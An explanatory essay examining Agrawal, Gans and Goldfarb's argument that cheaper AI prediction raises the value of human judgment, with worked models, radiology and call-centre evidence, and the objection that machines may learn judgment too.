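# Does cheap AI prediction make human judgment more valuable? Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's argument and the full-automation objection

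## The claim that cheap prediction makes human judgment more valuable

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, argue that artificial intelligence (AI) amounts to a fall in the cost of prediction. They define prediction as using known information to generate missing information, which includes diagnosis and translation as well as forecasting. When an input gets cheaper, the things people use with it tend to become more valuable, and the economists argue that human judgment is one of them. By judgment they mean working out how much each outcome is worth to the person or organisation making the decision. People would then lose work in forecasting and diagnosis but gain work in deciding how to act on the results. Critics doubt that this gain will last, because AI may come to make these judgments too.

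The argument appears mainly in four works. Gans, with Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016), set out the reasoning about prices in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, a short article for the *Harvard Business Review* website. The book *Prediction Machines* (2018) added advice for managers. Goldfarb summed up that advice in a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, saying that managers should find the prediction problems in their organisation, then ask what data those problems require and what they themselves care about. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) provided a formal model of when prediction and judgment complement each other in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. *Power and Prediction* (2022) added that the large gains will come only when whole systems of decisions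 are redesigned, which can also change who decides.

### The price logic

Two goods are complements if more or better of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Agrawal explains complements with golf in Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), another podcast interview. If clubs get cheaper, people buy more clubs and then want more balls, so balls become more valuable even though the balls themselves haven't changed. The 2016 article gives an example of both effects. Semiconductors made arithmetic cheap, and camera makers switched from chemistry to arithmetic to produce photographs, which made film chemicals less valuable and digital camera parts more valuable.

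Cheap prediction should work the same way. People do more of the predicting they already did, such as spotting fraud or forecasting how much stock a shop will need. They also start to use prediction for many problems that nobody used to think of as prediction. Programmers once steered vehicles with rules (if an object approaches, slow down), which worked well enough in a warehouse but not on a city street, where there were too many situations to write rules for. Developers instead trained the machine on millions of miles of sensor readings and the matching human decisions to steer, brake or accelerate, so that it could predict what a human driver would do. Translation changed in a similar way. Agrawal says that a student learns the rules of Spanish and then the exceptions, whereas the machine gets thousands of professionally translated documents and predicts how a new English sentence would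 be translated.

When prediction gets cheaper, the effect on other inputs depends on whether they compete with it or are used alongside it. Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb divide every human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome, and illustrate the division with a visit to the doctor. X-rays and blood tests are data. The diagnosis, with the likely result of each treatment, is prediction. Weighing the treatments against the patient's age, family and feelings about side effects is judgment, and giving the treatment is action. A machine's diagnosis can replace the doctor's, so human prediction loses value, much as human arithmetic did. Data, judgment and action become more valuable, because machines need data to learn from, and a diagnosis is useless until someone weighs it and acts on it. The economists expect cheaper diagnosis to be done more often, which would catch more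 conditions early and create more treatment decisions that need judgment.

So far the argument covers only demand, but pay also depends on supply. Golf balls keep their higher value only as long as nobody can make unlimited numbers of them at the old price. A reader commenting on the 2016 article made this point about empathy, arguing that if AI displaces coders and investment bankers, they will look for work that requires human warmth, and the extra competition will lower the pay for it.

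### Telling prediction from judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give their simplest illustration, an umbrella, in the eighth chapter of *Prediction Machines* (online as O'Reilly's *The Value of Judgment*). They write that knowing the chance of rain doesn't help if you don't know how much you like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella. Suppose the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain. Someone who minds getting soaked five times as much as carrying an umbrella should take it, since 40% of five is two, which is more than one. Someone who minds getting soaked only twice as much should leave it at home. Neither person could learn how much they mind getting soaked from a better forecast.

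Agrawal and colleagues formalize this in their 2019 chapter. A decision maker picks an action, x, without knowing the state of the world, θ, which represents the uncertain conditions that affect how the action turns out. The payoff, u(x, θ), is the value of the result. Prediction narrows down θ. Textbook decision theory takes the function u as given, but Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know it. They define judgment as the process of working out u for one pairing of action and state at a time, which takes time and effort.

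Credit card fraud shows why judgment is worth the effort. A bank deciding whether to approve a transaction needs a prediction of the probability of fraud, but it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer or approving a thief. Suppose, for illustration, that approving a fraudulent purchase costs $500, refusing an honest one costs $20 in annoyance and lost business, and a correct decision costs nothing. At a 10% probability of fraud, approving has an expected loss of $50 and refusing has one of $18, so the bank should refuse. If refusing an honest customer would instead cost $100 because the customer is a valued one, refusing has an expected loss of $90, and the bank should approve. In general, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds H/(H + F), where H is the cost of refusing an honest customer and F is the cost of approving a thief. The bank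 has to supply H and F itself, because the machine predicts only the probability.

If the bank knew for certain which purchases were fraudulent, it would hardly need H and F. It would only need to know that approving honest customers is better than refusing them, and that the reverse is true for thieves. So very good prediction can also make some judgment unnecessary. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) write in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that "not all human judgment will be a complement to AI", and the formal model shows when it will be and when it won't.

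By 2019, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb used "judgment" to mean only the discovery of payoffs, which is much narrower than the everyday sense. In ordinary speech, a person of good judgment is often someone who guesses well about what will happen, which they would call prediction. Their own usage was looser in 2016, when their examples of what would gain value included ethics and emotional support. Their model also assumes that only humans exercise judgment, on the ground that no AI of the time could work out a utility function "that resides with humans". That assumption depends on the technology of the time and does not follow from the argument about prices.

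### Radiology since 2016

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's favourite test case is radiology, and it began with a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2016 Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most.

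Agrawal and colleagues took up the remark in their 2019 chapter, using a deliberately simplified version of a radiologist's job. The radiologist looks at an image and tells another physician how likely the various possibilities are, which is prediction. A machine might instead give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant, and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must then choose whether to do a biopsy or leave the mass alone. Judgment is working out the payoff of each of these two actions in each of the three states, six payoffs in all. Better machine prediction should mean fewer invasive examinations, because physicians can be more confident about doing nothing.

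None of this implies that radiologists will do the judging. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb leave open whether the specialist is the right person to weigh up a biopsy, or whether the decision will move to a physician further along the chain of care or to a new occupation that merges radiology with pathology. Their theory implies gains for whoever ends up judging, so radiologists could have lost out even if it were entirely true.

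Ten years on, radiologists are doing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, who puts the growth in active US radiologists over the decade at about 10% and speaks of a "huge shortage". In Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, the official US profile of the profession, radiologists held 28,700 jobs in 2025 and earned a median of $420,860 that May. The bureau projects 3% more jobs by 2035, the same rate as for all occupations and slightly below the 4% for physicians and surgeons together. (An earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate, of 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, looks like evidence of a fall. It comes from a different series, with a sampling error of about 5%, so the two numbers don't make a trend.)

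Pay is higher in private surveys. The average that made headlines in 2026 was $571,000, up 9% in a year, but only about 177 radiologists answered that survey, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Another survey, in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, put pay at $609,684, up 6.6%. The level of pay is very uncertain, but it rose in both surveys.

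This is strong evidence against the forecast that the profession would soon have no future. (Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work together with AI.) But it only weakly supports the claim that cheap prediction raises the value of judgment, because other factors could keep pay high even if the value of judgment hadn't changed. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, so demand for scans would have risen anyway. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that a machine missed. Radiologists also consult with colleagues, monitor patients and in some cases carry out procedures, and Herpfer argues that they spend more time on these tasks when software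 speeds up the reading.

If anything, the pay figures are a little awkward for the argument. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb class reading images as prediction, so cheaper machine reading should have lowered the value of human reading. Perhaps it has, and the rest of the job has more than made up for it; a salary covers the whole job, so we can't tell from pay alone. Or perhaps the machine is not yet a full substitute. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, prioritise urgent scans and sometimes draft an interpretation. Wu still wants trainees to learn to read scans, because a doctor who can't read them won't notice when the machine gets one wrong. On that account, radiologists still do a good deal of predicting, if only as a check. A proper test of the claim would need separate prices for reading the scan and deciding about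 the biopsy.

This checking requires experts, who may become harder to train. In their commentary *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones and Patrick O'Donnell (2026) warn that AI may be absorbing the routine work that beginners used to learn from. They are concerned with the technologists who run the scanners, but the same worry applies to anyone who learns to weigh diagnoses by first making many of them.

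### What the first book missed

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have twice said that *Prediction Machines* got something wrong, and the two errors point in opposite directions. The first was about businesses, and IET's *Book review Power and Prediction* reports that *Power and Prediction* begins with the words "We were wrong". In University of Toronto's *Power and prediction*, an interview about the book, Goldfarb explained that the three had expected a revolution, but by 2021 most of the companies they dealt with had found only small improvements. They came to blame the slow work of rebuilding organisations around the technology, which had also been slow with steam and electricity.

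The second error was to greatly underestimate how fast the technology would move in some areas. Asked in 2026 what the book got wrong, Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that he had not anticipated "how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems". The book's examples of disruption came largely from driving and radiology, but self-driving vehicles took longer than Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected, and there are still plenty of radiologists. The book barely considered chatbots, although it did discuss machine translation. Yet a chatbot fits the definition of a prediction machine exactly because, as Agrawal explained to the Technology Policy Institute, it produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, using patterns learned from text on the internet.

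Goldfarb now thinks the book's ideas were right but its emphasis was wrong. The book argued that AI makes prediction cheap, that people find unexpected uses for anything that becomes cheap, and that data and judgment are complements to prediction. For the first few years, he and his coauthors focused on finding existing prediction problems and on the complements. The unexpected uses "kind of got lost", and he now thinks they may be the biggest part of the story.

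According to the full-automation objection, AI general enough to turn conversation and programming into prediction may also turn judgment into prediction, and so handle both parts of a decision. People would then lose the role that cheap prediction was supposed to make more valuable.

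## When better prediction raises the value of judgment and when it lowers it

In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's models, better prediction can raise or lower the value of judgment, depending on how quickly people judge and on what their judgment is good at noticing. This is less simple than the analogy in which judgment is to prediction what golf balls are to clubs, which implies that cheaper prediction should make judgment more valuable as long as only people can judge.

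### The model of 2019

Agrawal and colleagues model a choice between a safe action, which pays S whatever happens, and a risky action, which pays either R or r, where R > S > r. The world is in state 1 with probability μ and state 2 with probability 1 − μ. The decision maker doesn't know what the risky action would pay in either state, but believes that in each state it would pay R with probability v. Prediction reveals which state holds. Judgment reveals what the risky action would pay in one particular state.

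Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A patient has one of two conditions, and condition 1 is the likelier, at 60%. A drug is worth 0.7 to her in either case. An operation would be worth 1 or 0, depending on the condition and on how she feels about the risks and the recovery. Before thinking it through, she gives it a 50% chance of being worth having for condition 1, and the same for condition 2. The diagnosis is prediction. Working out whether she would want the operation if she had condition 1 is judgment. (So R = 1, r = 0, S = 0.7, v = 0.5 and μ = 0.6.)

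Judgment takes time. In each period the decision maker reaches an answer with probability λ, and otherwise has to try again in the next period, when any payoff is worth only a fraction δ of what it was. Adding up the chances of success in the first period, the second and so on, each discounted for the delay, gives

λ̂ = λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ).

This number, the judgment efficiency λ̂, is the share of a payoff that is left after the wait for a decision. If the patient has a 50% chance of deciding in any given week, and each week's delay reduces the benefit by 10%, λ̂ is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If she can decide at once, it is 1.

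Agrawal and colleagues make two assumptions about the payoffs. The first is that the safe action is better for someone who knows nothing more, which holds here because the operation is worth 0.5 on average and the drug 0.7. The second is that the safe action is still better for someone who learns that the risky action is good in one state and bad in the other, but doesn't know which state they are in. This also holds, because an undiagnosed patient who knew the operation was right only for condition 1 would get 0.6 from it on average, less than the drug's 0.7.

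Under these assumptions, prediction without judgment has no value. Suppose the patient learns that she has condition 1, but nobody has worked out whether she would want the operation for it. The operation is still worth 0.5 on average, so she takes the drug, as she would have anyway. Prediction alone was useful to the bank in the fraud example because the bank already knew which action suited each state. The model rules out such prior knowledge by giving the risky action the same chance of turning out well in both states.

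Judgment without prediction can be worth something, but much of it may be wasted. An undiagnosed patient should start by thinking about condition 1, because she probably has it. If she decides that the operation would be wrong for condition 1, she should stop there and take the drug, because the operation would be worth only 0.4 to her on average even if it turned out to be ideal for condition 2. If she decides that it would be right for condition 1, she can have it straight away, for an expected value of 0.8, or think about condition 2 and have it only if it would be right for that too. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result in their Proposition 1, which states that without a prediction it is never best to commit in advance to judging both states, or to go on judging after bad news about the first.

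In this model, prediction helps judgment by saving the effort of judging states that will not occur. For example, a patient with a diagnosis has to think only about the condition she has.

### Where the effect changes sign

Any patient can take the drug without thinking, for a payoff of 0.7. A diagnosed patient who thinks through her choice expects 0.85λ̂, since half the time she will want the operation (worth 1) and half the time the drug (worth 0.7). An undiagnosed patient expects 0.75λ̂ if she thinks about condition 1 only, or 0.35λ̂ + 0.425λ̂² if she goes on to condition 2 after good news about condition 1. The table assumes that each patient picks her best option.

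| Judgment efficiency (λ̂) | Payoff without a diagnosis | Payoff with a diagnosis | Value of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.7000 | 0.7000 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.7000 | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.90 | 0.7000 | 0.7650 | 0.0650 |
| 0.94 | 0.7050 | 0.7990 | 0.0940 |
| 0.95 | 0.7161 | 0.8075 | 0.0914 |
| 1.00 | 0.7750 | 0.8500 | 0.0750 |

At an efficiency of 0.80, judgment is so slow that it isn't worth the wait even for a diagnosed patient, so the diagnosis has no value. Above about 0.82, the diagnosed patient starts to think the decision through, and the diagnosis becomes more valuable as her judgment gets faster. Its value peaks at an efficiency of about 0.941 and then falls.

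The value of a diagnosis falls beyond that point because the undiagnosed patient then finds it worthwhile to go on to condition 2. Quicker judgment now helps her with both conditions but helps the diagnosed patient with only one, so it becomes a way to manage without a diagnosis.

This is Proposition 2 of the chapter. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the probability of receiving a prediction, e, and judgment efficiency are complements below a threshold and substitutes above it. The relation works in both directions, so we can use the same numbers to see how prediction changes the value of better judgment. Raising efficiency from 0.85 to 0.90 is worth nothing to the undiagnosed patient and 0.0425 to the diagnosed patient. Raising it from 0.95 to 1 is worth 0.059 to the undiagnosed patient and still only 0.0425 to the diagnosed patient.

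Agrawal and colleagues write in their abstract that prediction and judgment are "complements as long as judgment is not too difficult". This is true but gives only one limit, because under Proposition 2 the two are substitutes when judgment is easy. Someone who read only the abstract could conclude that the easier judgment is, the more surely it complements prediction.

Efficiency can be above 0.941, close as that is to 1, simply because delay does little harm. If waiting a week reduces the patient's benefit by 5%, she passes the threshold once she has a 44% chance of deciding in any given week, which doesn't seem unusual. The threshold also depends on how uncertain the diagnosis is. If condition 1 had a probability of 70%, thinking about condition 2 would never be worth the delay, and prediction and judgment would not be substitutes at any efficiency.

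The results so far concern slight improvements in judgment. Better prediction can make these less valuable while making it more valuable to have a judge at all. At an efficiency of 0.95, for example, better judgment and better prediction are already substitutes, yet having a judge adds 0.108 to the payoff with a diagnosis and 0.016 without one. In this model, a judge is never worth less with prediction than without it, because prediction is useless to someone who can't judge. An employer with a good prediction machine might therefore pay more to have a judge but less to make the judge quicker.

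### Reasons to stop and reasons to go ahead

In a December 2016 draft, Agrawal and colleagues had already found that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgment and lowers the value of others, but they distinguished the two kinds differently. In that model, the decision maker starts with a fair idea of the payoffs. The risky action normally pays R in a good state and r in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. Sometimes it also has a hidden opportunity, which adds Δ to R, or a hidden cost, which subtracts Δ. Judgment is the ability to notice these hidden opportunities and costs.

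In the patient's case, suppose the operation is normally worth 1 for one condition and 0 for the other, and Δ is 0.5. Without a diagnosis, the operation is worth 0.5 on average, so she takes the drug. Noticing a hidden cost doesn't change her decision, because she wasn't going to have the operation. Noticing a hidden opportunity does, because it raises the operation's average value to 0.75. If she learns that she has the condition for which the operation normally works, she will choose the operation. Noticing a hidden opportunity then doesn't affect her decision, but noticing a hidden cost does, because it cuts the operation's value to 0.5 and makes the drug the better choice.

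Judgment is valuable only when it changes a decision. Good prediction makes people bolder, so it raises the value of noticing reasons to stop and lowers the value of noticing reasons to go ahead. On this account, better prediction should raise the value of a reviewer who can see what is wrong with a promising project, and lower the value of an investor who is good at backing projects that look as likely to fail as to succeed.

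If someone is equally good at noticing both, better prediction makes that skill more valuable only if the risky action can lose more than twice what it can gain (S − r > 2(R − S)). The patient's case just meets this condition, since she could lose 0.7 and gain 0.3. If the drug were worth 0.65, her case would not meet it.

The two models also lead to different conclusions about whether people with better judgment should prefer more frequent or more accurate predictions. When hidden costs are large, the 2016 draft recommends that people who are better at spotting them choose a machine that predicts more often but less accurately, because they will sometimes call off the risky action anyway. In the 2019 chapter, accuracy becomes more important relative to frequency as judgment improves. The direction of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how one defines judgment.

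### Computers, AI and three kinds of skill

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb returned to the question in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), with a broader model that covers computers as well as AI. They divide a worker's ability into three parts. Implementation skill is being good at carrying out the work, such as doing calculations or making a diagnosis. Payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given state, which is close to what they called judgment in 2019. Opportunity judgment, which is new, is spotting something worth starting or improving.

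In the simplest version, a designer improves a product step by step. At each step, the designer sees a further improvement with probability γ, and the work ends when none comes to mind. If each improvement brings a net benefit M, the process is worth γM/(1 − γ) on average. Suppose design software raises M from 10 to 12. The value of the process then rises from 10 to 12 for a designer with γ = 0.5, and from 40 to 48 for one with γ = 0.8. The second designer gains more because they see more opportunities and so use the software more often. Opportunity judgment always complements the tool in this model, but this result assumes that the tool doesn't change how many opportunities anyone sees.

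Better prediction is less certain to raise the value of payoff judgment. Payoff judgment matters only after the work has succeeded, since knowing the right treatment for a disease is no use if the diagnosis is wrong. So it complements the tool if and only if the tool makes success more likely. A useful tool may not do that, because people with better tools also try less hard. In the paper's medical example, the machine's help outweighs the doctor's reduced effort, so diagnoses get more accurate and payoff judgment becomes more valuable. In another example, with a different formula for success, the drop in effort exactly cancels the tool's help. The worker succeeds as often as before with less effort, and payoff judgment becomes no more valuable.

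Implementation skill normally loses value, since the tool does the same job. The result that holds most generally, then, is about spotting opportunities, which is not what the 2019 chapter meant by judgment. For judgment in that older sense, the answer is still "it depends". (Opportunity judgment is also not the same as noticing the hidden opportunities of 2016. Those were reasons to take a risk that was already on the table, and better prediction made noticing them less valuable.)

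Agrawal and colleagues use the model to explain why studies find that computers widen pay gaps between workers, while AI often narrows productivity gaps. If workers differ a lot in implementation skill and less in opportunity judgment, a new tool first narrows the gap by helping the less skilled. As the tool improves, differences in judgment begin to matter more than differences in implementation skill, and the gap widens again. They suggest that computers may already have reached the later phase and that AI may still be in the earlier one. This could well be right, but it is hard to test at present. Both narrowing and widening gaps fit the theory unless someone can predict the turning point, and calculating that point requires knowing how much workers vary in each kind of skill.

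### A call centre and a discredited study

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) made this case to a wider audience in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They compared a study of a call centre with a study of a materials laboratory. The two seemed to point in opposite directions, and the economists argued that judgment explained the difference.

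In the call centre, AI helped the weakest workers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster and slightly worse. (The magazine article gives an average of 14%, and 34% for novices. Those are the figures in the working paper of the same title, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023).)

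Agrawal and colleagues explain this by saying that good agents had stood out mainly by predicting the best reply to a customer, which the machine could now do equally well. Judging how bad different mistakes would be mattered less, because the stakes were low and most agents could do it. The researchers add that call-centre wages may rise in India relative to the United States as a result.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later study of customer service, also found that AI helps with this work. In an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, randomly chosen agents received an assistant that helped diagnose customers' problems. They identified the problems faster, finished chats sooner and received better ratings. However, both studies bear mainly on the other half of the theory, in which machine prediction replaces human prediction, and give little support to the claim about judgment.

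Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that AI in a materials laboratory raised the output of the top tenth of scientists by 81% and did little for the less skilled. On his account, the best scientists could tell which of the machine's suggestions were promising, while others wasted expensive laboratory tests on false leads. He concluded that better machine prediction makes human judgment more valuable, and Agrawal and colleagues quoted him saying so. If the study had held up, it would have been close to an ideal test, because a machine made the predictions, people judged them, and the difference between good and bad judges could be measured.

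The study can't be used. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the truth of the research. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said in the same statement that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. The online repository that hosted the paper has since removed it, according to The Atlantic. The magazine article appeared in the June 2025 issue without a warning, perhaps because the issue had already gone to press. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, which followed in July, doesn't cite the study.

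That paper relies on three studies in which AI helped stronger performers more, or in a different way. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small businesses in Kenya access to AI advice, and the lowest-performing ones did not benefit. Matteo Tranchero found that data-driven predictions increased innovation more at companies with deeper knowledge of their field. Toni Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. It made the weaker debaters clearer and improved the stronger ones' credibility, rhetoric, refutation and argument quality.

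Agrawal and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems fair. A struggling business might fail to use good advice because it has no money to act on it. A company that knows its field well may be better at both predicting and judging. The debating result comes closest to separating the skills, but only if clarity counts as implementation and the rest as judgment, and rhetoric could count as either. None of the three studies measured how well anyone worked out payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any research examines implementation skill, payoff judgment and opportunity judgment separately.

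The evidence about opportunities is somewhat better, though it predates the current wave of AI. When Microsoft's Kinect sensor gave researchers a cheap machine-vision tool, Florenta Teodoridis found that specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who could see uses for the tool did better. That fits the 2025 model well. But the study is about who finds uses for a new tool, so it doesn't settle whether cheaper prediction raises the value of deciding what outcomes are worth.

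## Whether machines can take over judgment

The mathematics of these models does not require the judge to be human. That is a separate assumption. In a footnote to the 2019 chapter, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that, so far as their results are about what humans do better than machines, they assume "only humans can do judgment". If a machine could work out payoffs, prediction and judgment would still be complements or substitutes under the same conditions, but the machine's owner would receive the reward for judging.

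The economists have defended this assumption on two different grounds. In 2019 they appealed to the limits of the AI of the time, and Agrawal and colleagues had likewise called judgment uniquely human "at the moment" in their 2018 working paper. Advances in AI could make that claim false. *Prediction Machines* makes a stronger claim in its chapter on judgment, which O'Reilly hosts online. It says that only humans can express the relative rewards of different actions, which seems meant to hold however good the technology becomes.

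AI researchers have always aimed to go beyond prediction. Wladawsky-Berger (2020) quotes the Harvard professor David Parkes, who describes AI as the pursuit of machines that "act purposefully to make decisions". People could give such machines judgment by writing it down for them, or the machines could learn it from what people do.

### Writing judgment down

Agrawal and colleagues cover the written kind in an extension of their 2019 model. The world now has N possible states, and state i has probability μᵢ. The machine can identify states 1 to m exactly. For the remaining states, it can tell only that one of them holds, so the decision maker falls back on the safe action. In states 1 to k, people already know the best action and have programmed it into the machine. In states k+1 to m, the machine identifies the state and a person then has to think about what to do. The expected payoff is

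V = (μ₁ + … + μₖ)A + (μₖ₊₁ + … + μₘ)λ̂A + (μₘ₊₁ + … + μ_N)S,

where A = vR + (1 − v)S is the average payoff once someone knows both the state and the best action in it. Judgment efficiency, λ̂, appears only in the middle term, because only those cases have to wait for a person.

Each patient at a hypothetical clinic has one of ten equally likely conditions. The invented payoffs are the same as before (so A = 0.85 and S = 0.7), and judgment efficiency is 0.9. The last column of the table shows how much the clinic would lose if its staff stopped judging and gave those patients the drug.

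| Clinic | Conditions programmed (k) | Conditions judged by people (m − k) | Conditions given the default | Average payoff | Value of human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.7710 | 0.0260 |
| Better prediction only | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.7840 | 0.0390 |
| More programming only | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.7965 | 0.0065 |
| Both | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8265 | 0.0065 |

People judge m − k conditions, so AI creates work for them if m grows faster than k and removes it if k grows faster. Agrawal and colleagues expect better prediction to raise m and so, other things being equal, to increase the use of human labour. But they point out that more human judgment gives employers more chances to study and program it, so growth in m would itself cause k to grow.

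The clinic gains more by programming the answer for a condition that the staff now judge than by identifying one more condition and leaving it to them. Before costs, the first adds 0.0085 to the average payoff and the second adds 0.0065. The second adds more only if judgment efficiency is above about 0.91, so replacing human judgment is especially worthwhile when it is slow.

Agrawal and colleagues doubt the assumption, common among economists, that humans will keep the most complex tasks. If nobody knows what to do in a very rare state except follow a default, a machine can follow the default too. They speculate that machines will handle both the most common states and the rarest, and people will judge those in between.

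The model doesn't explain where k comes from. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that people can encode judgment, but leave the process to future research. This is a large gap, because the full-automation objection is a claim that k will catch up with m.

### Learning judgment from decisions

Someone has to state a rule before anyone can program it. The 2019 chapter says this is fairly easy for self-driving vehicles, since people can describe what a car should do in each situation. *Prediction Machines*, in its ninth chapter (online as O'Reilly's *Predicting Judgment*), instead describes judgment about driving as too varied to code, so the car has to learn it by training. New drivers learn to brake comfortably for their passengers, and Waymo's cars had to learn this too. How much a passenger dislikes a sudden stop is a payoff, so the book itself has an example of a machine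 acquiring judgment.

Agrawal and colleagues described the general process in their 2016 draft. Suppose a bank employee keeps overruling the machine because she notices hidden costs in certain transactions. Each time she does, she gives the machine another example. With enough examples, it may predict when those costs arise and stop recommending the risky action. Prediction has then replaced her judgment.

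An employer could deliberately speed this up. People who are given a good prediction change their minds only when they have reasons to stop, so a machine that always showed its prediction would learn only those reasons. Agrawal and colleagues suggest sometimes withholding the prediction so that the machine can also learn people's reasons to go ahead.

A reviewer of *Prediction Machines* objected that more data and computing power would eventually automate most judgment, through something like an AI that predicts what a person would say after analysing the question (Bayesian Investor Blog, 2019). The reviewer still expected the book's model to work rather well in the near term.

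Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have named several obstacles to machines taking over judgment. One is that the machine needs willing trainers, and workers who expect it to replace them have a reason to sabotage the training. But people reveal much of their judgment just by doing their jobs. According to *Power and Prediction Book Summary*, a reader's chapter-by-chapter account of the 2022 book, the economists note that analysts have long inferred what people value from their choices, a method known as revealed preference. A loan officer could hide her judgment only by making worse loans. And because software is easy to copy, her employer could buy a system trained by another company's staff.

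Privacy is another obstacle, since a machine can't learn from information that people withhold. *Digital Hermits*, a later paper by Goldfarb, Jeanine Miklós-Thal, Avery Haviv and Catherine Tucker, suggests that this obstacle weakens as prediction improves. As Goldfarb explained to Justified Posteriors, a shopper might be happy to reveal what groceries she buys but not her religion. Once enough other people have revealed both, a company can infer her religion from her groceries, so she must either hide everything or give up on keeping her religion private.

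The 2016 draft also mentions rare events such as presidential elections, which happen only every four years and so provide too few cases to learn from. But forecasting the winner of an election is a prediction task, and human forecasters have no more past elections to learn from than machines do. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, notes that AI has been outperforming humans at forecasting geopolitical events. A better example would be a company deciding whether to close its only factory, although neither the company nor its managers would have earlier closures to learn from.

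Goldfarb now says that the judgment about rare events lies in deciding how much to spend on guarding against mistakes. He told the podcast Justified Posteriors that people might behave differently with a model that is right 99.99% of the time than with one that is right 99.9999% of the time. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, suggested that the model might already have this kind of judgment too. Goldfarb answered that any model will be imperfect somewhere, and someone must decide how to act on that. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a human has to make that decision.

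In the same interview Goldfarb added that tastes change, so what a machine has learned about someone's judgment may go out of date. The machine would then need a continuing supply of fresh data, but this is a much weaker requirement than needing human judges. A music service can keep up with its listeners' tastes by recording which songs they skip, without paying them for the data.

The remaining obstacle, according to Goldfarb, is that nobody observes the results of decisions that weren't made. A bank never finds out how a customer it refused would have behaved. Estimating those results takes some model of how the world works. When Fradkin objected that humans have the same problem, Goldfarb agreed. He suspects that large language models form such a model from their training text, though he knows of no rigorous work on this.

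Vivalt's results make this obstacle look smaller. She tested AI forecasts of the effects found in economics trials, using the plans that researchers had registered in advance. A treatment effect is the difference between what happens with a treatment and what would have happened without it, so forecasting one means filling in just the kind of gap Goldfarb had in mind. The forecasts were good enough that Vivalt asks what we gain from research that only modestly changes expectations. She adds that where decision makers have no trial to consult, AI only needs to forecast better than people do. (*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) is more cautious, and describes it as still unclear when and why AI predicts well in particular economic settings.)

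Still, judging a trial's result requires deciding how much it matters, as well as forecasting it. A government might learn from AI how much a training scheme would raise wages and still not know how much it should be willing to pay for the increase. A closer test of machine judgment would compare a model's prediction of what someone wants with what that person concludes after thinking it through.

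### Prat's university

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, argues in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019) that more data would not be enough for machines to take over judgment. Prat imagines a university that uses AI to choose its students. An algorithm trained on past students could predict an applicant's grades fairly well. But the university ultimately wants inspiring, successful and ethical alumni who will add to its reputation and finances, and it isn't sure how grades relate to those goals. Prat calls judgment an intrinsically different problem, "one that cannot be solved through the analysis of big data", and recommends theory or qualitative research instead.

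When Goldfarb was asked on Justified Posteriors whether prediction would gradually take over judgment, he said that Prat's comment covered "that exact idea": with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgment, and people move up to higher-level decisions. But Prat wrote nearly the reverse, and this description is much closer to Goldfarb's own 2016 draft.

Prat's example combines prediction and judgment. Whether students with high grades become successful alumni is what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call a prediction problem, and a university with decades of alumni records could use a machine to study it. How much the university should value a great teacher compared with a generous banker is a matter of judgment, and more facts about alumni won't settle it. The university's past choices might reveal the trade-off it has been making, but it may not want to keep making the same one.

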